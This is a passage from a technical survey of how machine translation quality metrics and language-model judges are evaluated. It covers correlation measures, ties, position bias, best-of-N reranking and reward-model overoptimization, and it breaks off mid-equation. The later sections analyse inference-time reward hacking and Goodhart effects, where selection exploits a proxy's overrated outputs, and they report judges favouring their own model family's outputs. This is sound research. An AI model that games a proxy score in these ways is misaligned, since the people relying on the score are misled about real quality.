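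The drop from 0.99 to −0.40 in the five-candidate example is an extreme case of restriction of range: a correlation usually falls when the texts differ less in quality, even if the metric is as accurate as before. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If true quality has standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ and the error has standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the Pearson correlation between score and quality is

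$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

If a metric has an error of 5 points, its correlation is 0.97 when the translations vary by 20 points and 0.51 when they vary by only 3.

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) shows the effects of grouping and range on the same English–German data. COMET's Spearman coefficient was 0.58 pooled, 0.46 within sources, and 0.20 within sources for those whose translations were all free of major errors. Many of those translations were tied in quality, so part of the last drop may be because there were few differences to detect.

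The effect of a small sample on a correlation can be mistaken for the effect of restricted range. At WMT 2019, correlations often fell when the organisers kept only the top few systems, so metrics seemed to stop working for the best ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, instead moved a window of four systems up the German–English ranking. BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Such swings occurred at every level of quality, with no consistent decline towards the top, so four systems are too few for a reliable coefficient.

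It would be wrong to correct a reranker's correlation for restricted range, as one might for a test given only to the best applicants. The reranker has to choose among the candidates in the list, so if they are all similar, its low correlation on them is the relevant one. A poor choice also matters less in that case, because when all the candidates lie within two points of each other, no choice can lose more than two points.

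### Ties

When annotators score translations by counting errors, many get the same score. In the English–German MQM data from WMT 2022, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source were tied, mostly because neither had any errors. COMET tied 1.3% of these pairs, while GPT-4, when prompted for a score, tied 69.6% because it kept returning the same few numbers.

Variants of Kendall's coefficient differ mainly in how they handle ties. Let $T_h$ be the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, $T_m$ the number tied only in the metric scores, and $T_{hm}$ the number tied in both. Deutsch and colleagues compare the variants on six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Metric 2 gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which reproduces none of the six ties in the human scores.

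| Measure | Formula | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | $(C - D)$ / all pairs | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| $\tau_b$ | $(C - D)/\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}$ | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| $\tau_{13}$ (WMT 2013) | $(C - D)/(C + D)$ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | $(C + T_{hm})$ / all pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Only the last measure, which Deutsch and colleagues propose, clearly scores the better metric higher. It is the share of pairs that the metric orders or ties correctly. In several years WMT used another variant that counted every tie in the metric's scores as a mistake. Under that rule, one metric that often gave ties scored −0.459 on the 2022 data, and breaking its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15.

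Ties can also remove difficult sources from the calculation. If a metric gives all candidates for a source the same score, most coefficients require dividing by zero, so researchers usually leave that source out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores into a few coarse steps, its within-source correlation rose substantially because the sources with close scores dropped out.

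Pairwise accuracy with ties would unfairly penalise COMET, because it almost never gives two translations exactly the same score. Tie calibration solves this by treating two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold $\varepsilon$, chosen to give the highest accuracy on the test set. Suppose the annotators had given candidates A, B and C 88 points each. The metric's scores for them, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.87, would miss all three ties, giving an accuracy of 70%. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, all three pairs become ties, the other seven stay in the right order, and the accuracy is 100%. The best threshold depends on how common ties are, so it may not suit other data.

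On the WMT 2022 English–German data, a dummy metric that ties every pair has an accuracy of 53.4%, so accuracies calculated this way need a different baseline from the usual 50%. The best real metric reached 60.5%. Recognising ties doesn't help a reranker, because either of two equally good candidates will do. COMET was considerably better at identifying tied pairs than at ordering the others, so its accuracy overstates its ability to pick the better candidate.

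### Comparing whole systems

At the system level, exact ties are rare, but outliers are a serious problem. Mathur and colleagues looked at YiSi-2, a metric that compares the source and the translation directly. Its average scores for 22 English–German systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores. When they removed two unusually bad systems, the correlation fell to −0.01.

This is one reason why WMT switched in 2021 from Pearson's coefficient to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the annotators rank in the same order. Pairwise accuracy has a different flaw, because two systems that annotators can barely separate count as much as two that are far apart. *MT Evaluation* (Kocmi, 2022) reports that COMET agreed with annotators on 83.4% of 3,344 system pairs, but on 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs for which the human difference was statistically significant.

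Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore propose soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted that year:

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Here $p^h_{ij}$ is a p-value for the hypothesis that system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to the human scores, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the corresponding p-value for the metric's scores. To compute each one, we randomly swap the two systems' scores on some sentences and recompute the difference between their averages. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a difference at least as large as the original difference. A value near 0 means $i$ is clearly better, near 1 that it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable.

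| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |

In the last row, neither the annotators' scores nor the metric's scores distinguish the systems, and pairwise accuracy counts this as a complete failure. SPA also separates metrics better. On the WMT 2022 English–German data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while SPA gave each metric a different value.

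The second row is more debatable, because SPA penalises a metric's confidence whether it comes from bias or from detecting a real difference that the annotators' scores were too noisy to show. Noise also limits ordinary pairwise accuracy. Wei and Jia (2021) point out in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that even a perfect metric should not be expected to agree fully with noisy human scores.

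### Which measure fits which use

**Choosing a candidate** calls for a within-source measure, ideally computed on several candidates from the system that the reranker will serve. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) also counts how often the metric and the annotators have the same first choice. With its eight translations per source, a random choice would match the annotators' 12.5% of the time. But this count treats a near miss as a failure, and it would be 0 in the five-candidate example. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap in human score between the average candidate and the best one is closed by the selected candidate. This share is 87% in that example and −11% in the made-up table with the pooled correlation of 0.98. Even these measures describe texts that the metric did not help to select, and *Adding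 Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) finds that agreement is weaker on texts that it did help to select.

**Comparing systems** calls for SPA if the metric has to replace annotators. If it only supplements them, what matters is the share of annotation it saves. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, for two systems, this share is roughly the squared Pearson correlation between the human and metric score differences on the same sentences, provided the metric has scored far more sentences than the annotators have. With a correlation of 0.5, the metric therefore saves about a quarter of the annotation.

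Pooled correlation makes sense when the goal is to predict a score, for example to decide which translations need a human editor, because accounting for the difficulty of idioms is part of that task. If the exact score matters, one also needs the average error, because a metric that doubled every improvement would still have a Pearson correlation of 1.

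## How closely learned metrics track human judgment

Learned metrics agree best with human judgment when they are used to compare whole systems, because their errors on single passages partly cancel out over a test set. Researchers often rely on such comparisons without human evaluation. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

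### Whole systems

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from 48 metrics and language models with annotators' ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. The organisers chose source texts for their difficulty, and many are a paragraph long. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracies, and the segment-level figures are pairwise accuracies with ties, computed within each source.

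| Scorer | What it uses | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | a prompt asking for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | the same prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word vectors to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | human ratings as training data | 0.727 | 0.539 |
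| COMET (2022 version) | human ratings as training data | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | the same, but no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only sentinel | the source alone | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The sentinel gives every system the same average score, so 0.509 is roughly what a metric would get with no information about the translations. CometKiwi scored barely higher. COMET did worse than chrF, which only counts matching strings of letters, and this surprised the organisers too. COMET put 83.4% of system pairs in the annotators' order on the older data in the previous section, but the comparable figure for 2025 is 70.1%.

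Some of the systems had used COMET or a related metric in training, which distorts the ranking. When Lavie and colleagues left them out, COMET rose to 0.770 and CometKiwi to 0.551, both still below chrF's 0.786. The organisers also suggest that the difficult sources, the wider choice of languages and the smaller number of passages may have contributed, but they don't have a full explanation. chrF is no alternative for a reranker because it needs a reference. It is also more sensitive than COMET to the quality of that reference. Its agreement with annotators was 0.152 lower for the three language pairs with poor references than for those with the best references, compared with a difference of 0.043 for COMET.

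Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a score difference between two systems has to be to matter to people. A COMET difference of 0.0041 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant by the metric's own scores, but the difference has to reach 0.017 for an 80% chance that annotators' scores also differ significantly. For CometKiwi the two thresholds are 0.0046 and 0.048, so a system can gain several times the statistically significant amount without annotators noticing an improvement.

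The results for general language models are much more encouraging. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat neural metrics and fine-tuned models at the system level. Each model is prompted once for a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation. The official findings of WMT 2026, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), state a similar conclusion in their subtitle, "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". However, results from 2025 and 2026 aren't strictly comparable, because WMT changed its human evaluation in between. When Garland and Berger (*Pterodactyl*, 2026) designed their 2026 entry, they didn't know whether a score threshold that separated good translations from faulty ones under the old protocol would still work under the new one. They therefore chose a prompt whose accuracy changed little when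 they moved the threshold, even if another did slightly better at its best setting.

### Single passages

At the segment level, the language models no longer lead. Interpreting the accuracies requires knowing how often annotators' scores tied. The source-only sentinel scores every pair as a tie, so it is right only when the annotators' scores also tied. Its accuracy of 0.193 means that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A metric that never predicted a tie and ordered the other 81% at random would score about 0.40.

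CometKiwi's 0.484 is not far above that. It ordered at most about 60% of the untied pairs correctly, and that figure assumes none of its correct answers were ties. The same calculation gives at most 67% for COMET and 69% for YiSi-1.

Claude 4 scored below the random baseline, although it was one of the best at ranking systems. This is probably because it repeatedly gave the same few round numbers, as GPT-4 did on the 2022 data. Tie calibration can't separate identical scores; it can only treat nearly equal ones as ties. Repeated scores do little harm to system rankings, because a system with more good passages still gets a higher average over the whole test set.

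### Eight translations of one source

While preparing their entry for WMT 2026, Wu and colleagues tested metrics on the task a reranker performs, which is choosing among translations of the same source. They took 198 English passages with Chinese translations and 200 with Russian ones from the WMT 2025 human evaluation. For each passage, they randomly drew eight translations from the outputs of up to 18 systems, and they averaged the ESA scores of any translation that had more than one. They then compared the human ranking with the rankings from several QE models and from language models acting as judges.

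The judges see two translations at a time and answer that the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. To turn these answers into a ranking, Wu and colleagues use a round-robin vote, a method that Ramon Llull described for elections in the thirteenth century. Let $S(i,j)$ be the verdict when the prompt shows candidate $i$ first and candidate $j$ second: 1 if $i$ wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. Each candidate's score is

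$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j} S(i,j) - \sum_{j} S(j,i)$$

The second sum accounts for position bias, the tendency of language models to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Suppose a judge compares the three versions of the outbreak sentence. Between "predictably" and "on cue", it picks whichever comes first, so the two verdicts cancel. It picks "predictably" over "with announcement" in both orders, so "predictably" gains two points and "with announcement" loses two. It picks "on cue" over "with announcement" in one order and calls a tie in the other, so "on cue" gains one point and "with announcement" loses one. The totals are 2 for "predictably", 1 for "on cue" and −3 for "with announcement".

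The next table shows Kendall's coefficient ($\tau_a$) and how often each scorer's first choice matched the annotators'. The judges here answered without writing out any reasoning. The last column gives the share of pairs that remained tied after comparison in both orders.

| Scorer | $\tau_a$, Chinese | $\tau_a$, Russian | Best one picked, Chinese | Best one picked, Russian | Ties, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
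| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | – |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 15.2% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 0.052 | 0.086 | 14.1% | about 12.5% | 0.3% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.023 | 0.064 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 0.157 | 20.7% | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.167 | 0.224 | 21.7% | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 19.7% | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 0.306 | 20.2% | 36.0% | 13.9% |

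CometKiwi-23-XXL, a much larger successor to the 2022 model, had the highest Kendall coefficient of any metric in both directions. But the coefficients were only 0.052 and 0.086, which means it put about 53% and 54% of pairs in the human order, and it picked the best translation about as often as random choice would. MetricX did slightly better, picking the best translation 18% of the time. With 200 sources, chance alone moves these percentages by two or three points either way, so MetricX's result is probably more than luck, but not by much.

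The newest judges were far better at ordering the translations. Letting them reason first made almost no difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash's Kendall coefficient rose from 0.224 to 0.231 in Chinese and from 0.306 to 0.308 in Russian. But the newest judges' gain in picking the best translation was large only in Russian. In Chinese, Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest Kendall coefficient but picked the annotators' favourite only 17.7% of the time, slightly less often than MetricX.

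A tie adds nothing to $\tau_a$, so a judge that ties often gets a low coefficient even if its other verdicts are good. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave contradictory verdicts on 13.5% of the Chinese pairs when the order changed, which accounts for nearly all of its ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 51.4%. We can estimate accuracy on the decided pairs by ignoring ties in the human scores and dividing each coefficient by the share of pairs that the judge decided. By this estimate, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on about 62% of the Chinese pairs it decided and Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 63%. In Russian, both were right on about 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have left the harder pairs undecided, but the similar accuracy explains how it could pick the best Chinese translation as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash with less than half the coefficient.

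Wu and colleagues conclude that the metrics completely fail at this task. That seems fair for these translations, although counting only first choices treats a near miss as a failure.

### How much of the weakness is noise in the human scores

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how noisy human scores are. For each of 97 English passages from WMT 2025, professional translators rated ten Japanese translations, nine by machine translation systems and one by a person. Two translators rating the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100. When the same translator unknowingly rated a translation twice, the scores differed by almost 10 points.

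Contrastive ESA is meant to reduce this noise. Annotators see several translations of a document side by side and score them in steps of five points, with a description of what each range means. With three translations on the screen, the difference between annotators fell to 17 points and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. A fourth translation brought no further benefit. The quality of the neighbouring translations slightly affected scores, but this shouldn't matter much if the translations are arranged at random.

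This is an improvement, but a 17-point disagreement between two people about a single text is still almost as large as the gap between the best and worst translators' average scores. In that setting, the averages for the ten translators, nine of them machines, ranged from 64.5 to 83.2.

We can estimate how much such noise would hold back a perfect metric. If two annotators' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their scores differ on average by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\,\sigma$. A difference of 17 points means that $\sigma$ is about 15, and averaging two annotators reduces it to about 10.6. The formula for restriction of range from the previous section then gives the perfect metric's Pearson correlation, and for normally distributed scores Kendall's coefficient follows from it:

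$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + 10.6^2}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

If the true quality of the candidates has a standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ of 10 points, a metric that measured it perfectly would reach a Kendall coefficient of about 0.48, or 0.28 if the standard deviation is only 5 points. These figures are rough, and probably too low where the same person rates all the candidates, because a strict rater lowers all the scores without changing their order.

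By this standard, the judges' 0.31 in Russian is good, and possibly close to the best achievable with such data. The Russian ratings look especially noisy. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the second annotator's scores could identify the translations that the first had scored below 10 out of 100. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of these translations that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct. The F1 score for Russian was 13%, no better than that of the sentinel that has no access to the translation.

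But noise in the human scores can't explain why the metrics did so much worse than the judges. Both were compared with the same scores for the same translations, so the noise allowed agreement at least as high as the judges reached. The only exception would be if the judges shared the annotators' mistakes, such as favouring fluent but inaccurate translations. That may explain some of the gap between the metrics' 0.09 and the judges' 0.31, but hardly most of it.

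The same argument applies to the narrow range of quality here. Annotators ranked the professional reference translation in the middle for both directions, between 9th and 11th of 19 for Russian and between 11th and 13th for Chinese, so many of the machine translations were as good as a professional's. As noted above, COMET's within-source correlation fell to 0.20 among translations without major errors. But a narrow range makes the task harder for the judges too, and they still found differences that the metrics missed.

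Long passages could affect metrics more than human judges, since developers trained most metrics on shorter texts, but there is little evidence for this. SEGALE-QE, an entry in the 2025 campaign, splits each passage into sentences, matches them with the source, scores them with a version of MetricX and averages the scores. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.509, against 0.524 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25, which did not split passages. If length were the main problem, splitting should have helped, unless errors in matching the sentences cancelled out the gain.

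### The same metrics on shorter and more varied texts

Metrics agree with human judgment more often when the differences between translations are larger. The clearest case is the Esperanto study by de Gibert and de Gibert. They counted how often each metric ranked a pair of translations in the same order as the annotator, using three translations of 100 sentences in each direction.

| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
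|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

Neither COMET nor MetricX was trained on human ratings of Esperanto translations, although their underlying language models were trained on Esperanto text. Even so, their within-sentence Kendall coefficients, from 0.19 to 0.42, are several times CometKiwi's in the WMT 2026 study.

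This is partly because the three systems were easy to tell apart. The best was a multilingual translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, which won about half the comparisons. The second was a model with 61 million parameters that sometimes invented words or left source words untranslated, and the third was a fine-tuned Llama model that added, omitted or made up information. Even BLEU got two-thirds of the pairs right for translation into Spanish, so the task can't be very hard. COMET and MetricX also had a reference to compare with. Each figure is based on only about 300 pairs and a single annotator, so a difference of three or four points between two metrics means little.

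*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison with the WMT 2026 study because it also tested CometKiwi-23-XXL on English to Chinese. Six systems translated single sentences from WMT 2023. Three annotators compared each pair of translations and either chose the better one or rated them equal. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for English to Chinese and 0.75 for Russian to Chinese (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

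CometKiwi-23-XXL chose the same translation as the majority in 61.4% of Gao and colleagues' English–Chinese pairs, compared with about 53% in the WMT 2026 study. So the same metric can have a Kendall coefficient of 0.23 or 0.05 for the same translation direction, depending on the texts and on how people judged them. Gao and colleagues' pairs are easier because they are shorter, the systems are older and more uneven, and the percentages leave out ties and pairs on which the three annotators gave three different answers.

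The WMT 2026 figures are probably the better guide for a current system that generates several good translations of a paragraph. They could even overstate how closely metrics track human judgment, since the WMT translations came from different systems rather than a single model.

### Comparing two candidates directly

Unlike the metrics, the judges in the WMT 2026 study are large general-purpose models and are given two translations at once. The second difference seems to matter a good deal. In the 2025 campaign, GPT-4.1 scored translations one at a time and had about the same segment-level accuracy as CometKiwi. But when Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, compare translations in pairs, it clearly outperformed every metric they tested.

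*PEAR* (2026) isolates the effect of comparison in a small learned metric. The model reads the source and both candidates as one input and predicts the difference between their human scores:

$$\hat\Delta_{ab} \approx h(x, y_a) - h(x, y_b)$$

Here $h$ is the annotators' score, and a positive result favours $y_a$. As with Lee and colleagues' rescaled targets, recognising hard sources does little to reduce the training loss. To counter position bias, the loss includes the penalty $(\hat\Delta_{ab} + \hat\Delta_{ba})^2$, which is zero only when swapping the candidates leaves the size of the prediction unchanged and reverses its sign.

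On the WMT 2024 data, the pairwise models agreed better with annotators than ordinary QE models trained with the same encoders on the same ratings, but with one candidate at a time. Since only the form of the comparison differed, this is good evidence that pairwise scoring itself helps. The pairwise models also outperformed much larger metrics, including some that use references.

Some pairwise metrics do less well. MT-Ranker also reads two candidates together, but it predicts only which is better, not by how much. Gao and colleagues tested it alongside their own method, FiRE. In FiRE, a language model compares two translations separately for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, and the translation that wins on more of the three wins overall. If the count is even, faithfulness decides first, then fluency, then style. The table gives the share of pairs on which each method agreed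 with the annotators. In the last two columns, the human preference comes from MQM scores.

| Method | English–Chinese | Russian–Chinese | Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | English–German (MQM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 61.4% | 61.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 61.6% | 67.1% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| MT-Ranker XXL | 60.7% | 61.6% | 67.3% | 64.5% |
| FiRE | 65.3% | 70.1% | 72.4% | 66.3% |

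MT-Ranker was about as good as CometKiwi, and FiRE led by three or four points except in English–German, where both scoring metrics were slightly ahead. Asking the language model for a single overall verdict gave 64.3% and 66.7% in the first two columns, which means FiRE's advantage in English–Chinese comes more from the language model and direct comparison than from the three criteria. These leads are far smaller than the judges' lead over metrics in the WMT 2026 study, which suggests that direct comparison by a strong model is most useful when the translations are good and differ only slightly.

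Position bias can eliminate the benefit. When Gao and colleagues swapped the order of the two translations, MT-Ranker XXL's agreement with annotators fell from 61.6% to 41.9%. Across seven language models, an average of about a third of the verdicts on single criteria changed when the order was reversed, although FiRE's overall agreement stayed near 65%.

Language models also favour translations from their own family. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 chose the output of slightly earlier versions of themselves more often than people did. This matters for the WMT 2026 study, in which GPT-5.4 judged a pool that included translations by GPT-4.1. If a reranker's candidates all come from one model, this bias can't favour one system over another, but the judge might still prefer the candidate most typical of its family's style.

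Comparing every pair of candidates also takes a lot of computation. A round-robin vote in both orders requires 56 calls to the judge for eight candidates and 261,632 for 512. Wu and colleagues' final entry had eight candidates from each of two models. They reduced the number of calls from 240 to 142 by holding a vote within each group and then comparing only the two winners with the other group's candidates. *PEAR* describes a method for ranking whole systems that needs fewer comparisons, in which the metric compares every system's translation with one fixed translation of the same source. The method remains effective when the fixed translation is machine-generated, so a reranker could compare each candidate only with the greedy output, which would take one comparison per candidate.

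## Why picking the highest score exaggerates quality

A candidate can score highest because it is the best translation or because the metric overrates it. Usually it is some of both, so the winner's score is probably too high even if the metric's errors average zero across all candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much.

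### How much of the gain is real

Take all the candidates that a system might generate for one source. Let $P$ be a candidate's proxy score and $Q$ its true quality, both in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two are jointly normal with within-source correlation $r$, then

$$Q = rP + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is the part of quality that the score carries no information about. It is standard normal and independent of $P$, so choosing by $P$ leaves its average at 0. Write $a_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal values. Best-of-N selection then raises the score by $a_N$ and quality by $r\,a_N$. With $r = 0.4$:

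| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

Here, quality keeps rising with the score but more slowly, so the score overstates the improvement. Both gains grow slowly because $a_N$ is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N selection. Going from 8 candidates to 200 means scoring 25 times as many candidates, but it doesn't quite double either gain.

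A correlation of 0.4 may be optimistic. For normal variables it corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.26, but CometKiwi-23-XXL reached only 0.086 on the Russian translations in the WMT 2026 study. If we ignore ties and noise in the human scores, $r$ is then about 0.13, and choosing the highest-scoring of 200 candidates would improve quality by 0.37 standard deviations. These gains are relative to a random candidate. Greedy decoding usually does better than a random candidate, so the gain over greedy decoding is smaller.

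How large the overstatement is depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent normal noise $Z$, in the same units and with both averaging zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a candidate with score $p$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}\; p = r^2 p$$

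With $r = 0.4$, only 16% of the rise in the score reflects a real improvement in quality. At the other extreme, an ideal metric trained to minimise squared error would give each text its expected quality, so a one-point gain in score would mean a one-point gain in quality on average. The correlation could be 0.4 in both cases, so we can't infer from it how much a score overstates an improvement.

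### When more candidates make the choice worse

Degradation needs something else, namely bad candidates that the proxy rates very highly. Keep $r = 0.4$ for ordinary candidates, but suppose that 1% of what the system generates is 3 standard deviations worse than average and always gets the top score. In translation these might be fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. A list of $N$ candidates contains none of them with probability $0.99^N$, so the expected quality of the selected candidate is

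$$0.99^N \times 0.4\,a_N \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

| Candidates | Chance that the list contains an overrated one | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 24 | 21% | −0.03 |
| 50 | 39% | −0.64 |
| 200 | 87% | −2.45 |

Quality peaks at six candidates. A seventh would improve the choice among ordinary candidates by 0.034, but it has a 1% chance of being overrated, which would lower quality by about 3.5, for an expected loss of 0.035. With 7 to 23 candidates, picking the highest score still beats choosing at random, but by less than it does with six. With more than 23, it is worse than choosing at random. If only 0.1% of candidates were overrated, quality would peak at about 40 candidates but would still eventually fall.

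The damage looks milder if we count how often the selected candidate beats a random one, because a very bad choice then counts as only one loss. This win rate peaks at about 61% with eight or nine candidates and stays above half until there are nearly 40. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue for judging selection methods by win rate. Best-of-N selection does well by that standard, but they find it can still favour overrated candidates, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

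Such rare candidates barely change agreement measures. The overrated 1% lowers Kendall's coefficient from 0.26 to 0.24, and the share of pairs in the right order from 63% to 62%. Pearson's coefficient falls more, to 0.25, if the overrated candidates score 4 standard deviations above average. But a Pearson correlation of 0.25 isn't enough to reveal the problem. If score and quality were jointly normal with that correlation, the highest-scoring of 200 candidates would be 0.69 standard deviations better than average, whereas here it is 2.45 worse.

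Correlation describes the whole range of scores, while selection depends on the top of it. Rank all possible candidates by score, and let $q(u)$ be the average quality at percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. The winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$, so its expected quality is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

When the highest-scoring of 8 candidates is picked, half of the picks come from the top 8% of scores, but with 200 candidates, half come from the top 0.35%. A study in which people rate eight or ten candidates per source contains very few texts with scores that high.

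Khalaf and colleagues use this density to show that expected quality either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or changes direction exactly once. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose quality is 1 for scores in the top 0.1% or between the top 10% and the top 1%, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality is then 0.09 with one candidate, 0.73 with 25, 0.30 with 250 and 0.99 with 5,000. The theorem does hold if average quality at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is plausible for many metrics but needs checking.

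Stronger selection can raise quality before lowering it, or lower it from the start, depending on how common the overrated texts are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates both cases exactly for a small set of possible outputs. When the proxy overrated rare bad outputs, the true score rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. The true score fell from the start when the proxy overrated an output the system already produced often.

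### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, when discussing monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

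Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the jointly normal case. This is unavoidable with any inexact measure.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases in which the measure no longer tracks the goal, as with the overrated 1%.
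- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer but not more informative.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

Picking from a fixed list can produce only the regressional and extremal effects. The others require someone or something to change the texts in response to the score, as can happen when developers train a translation model on a metric.

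### An experiment with a large model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve for chatbot answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, so it scores a chatbot's answers much as a QE model scores translations. Paying people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

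They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to produce higher-scoring answers. To measure how far this moved the chatbot from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers $y$ that the optimised system gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become:

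$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the original probabilities and $\pi$ the new ones. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026), which is 1.2 for 8 candidates, 4.3 for 200 and 10 for 60,000. The true value is lower when a system generates the same text repeatedly, as translation systems often do.

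With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these curves fitted the true judge's average score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

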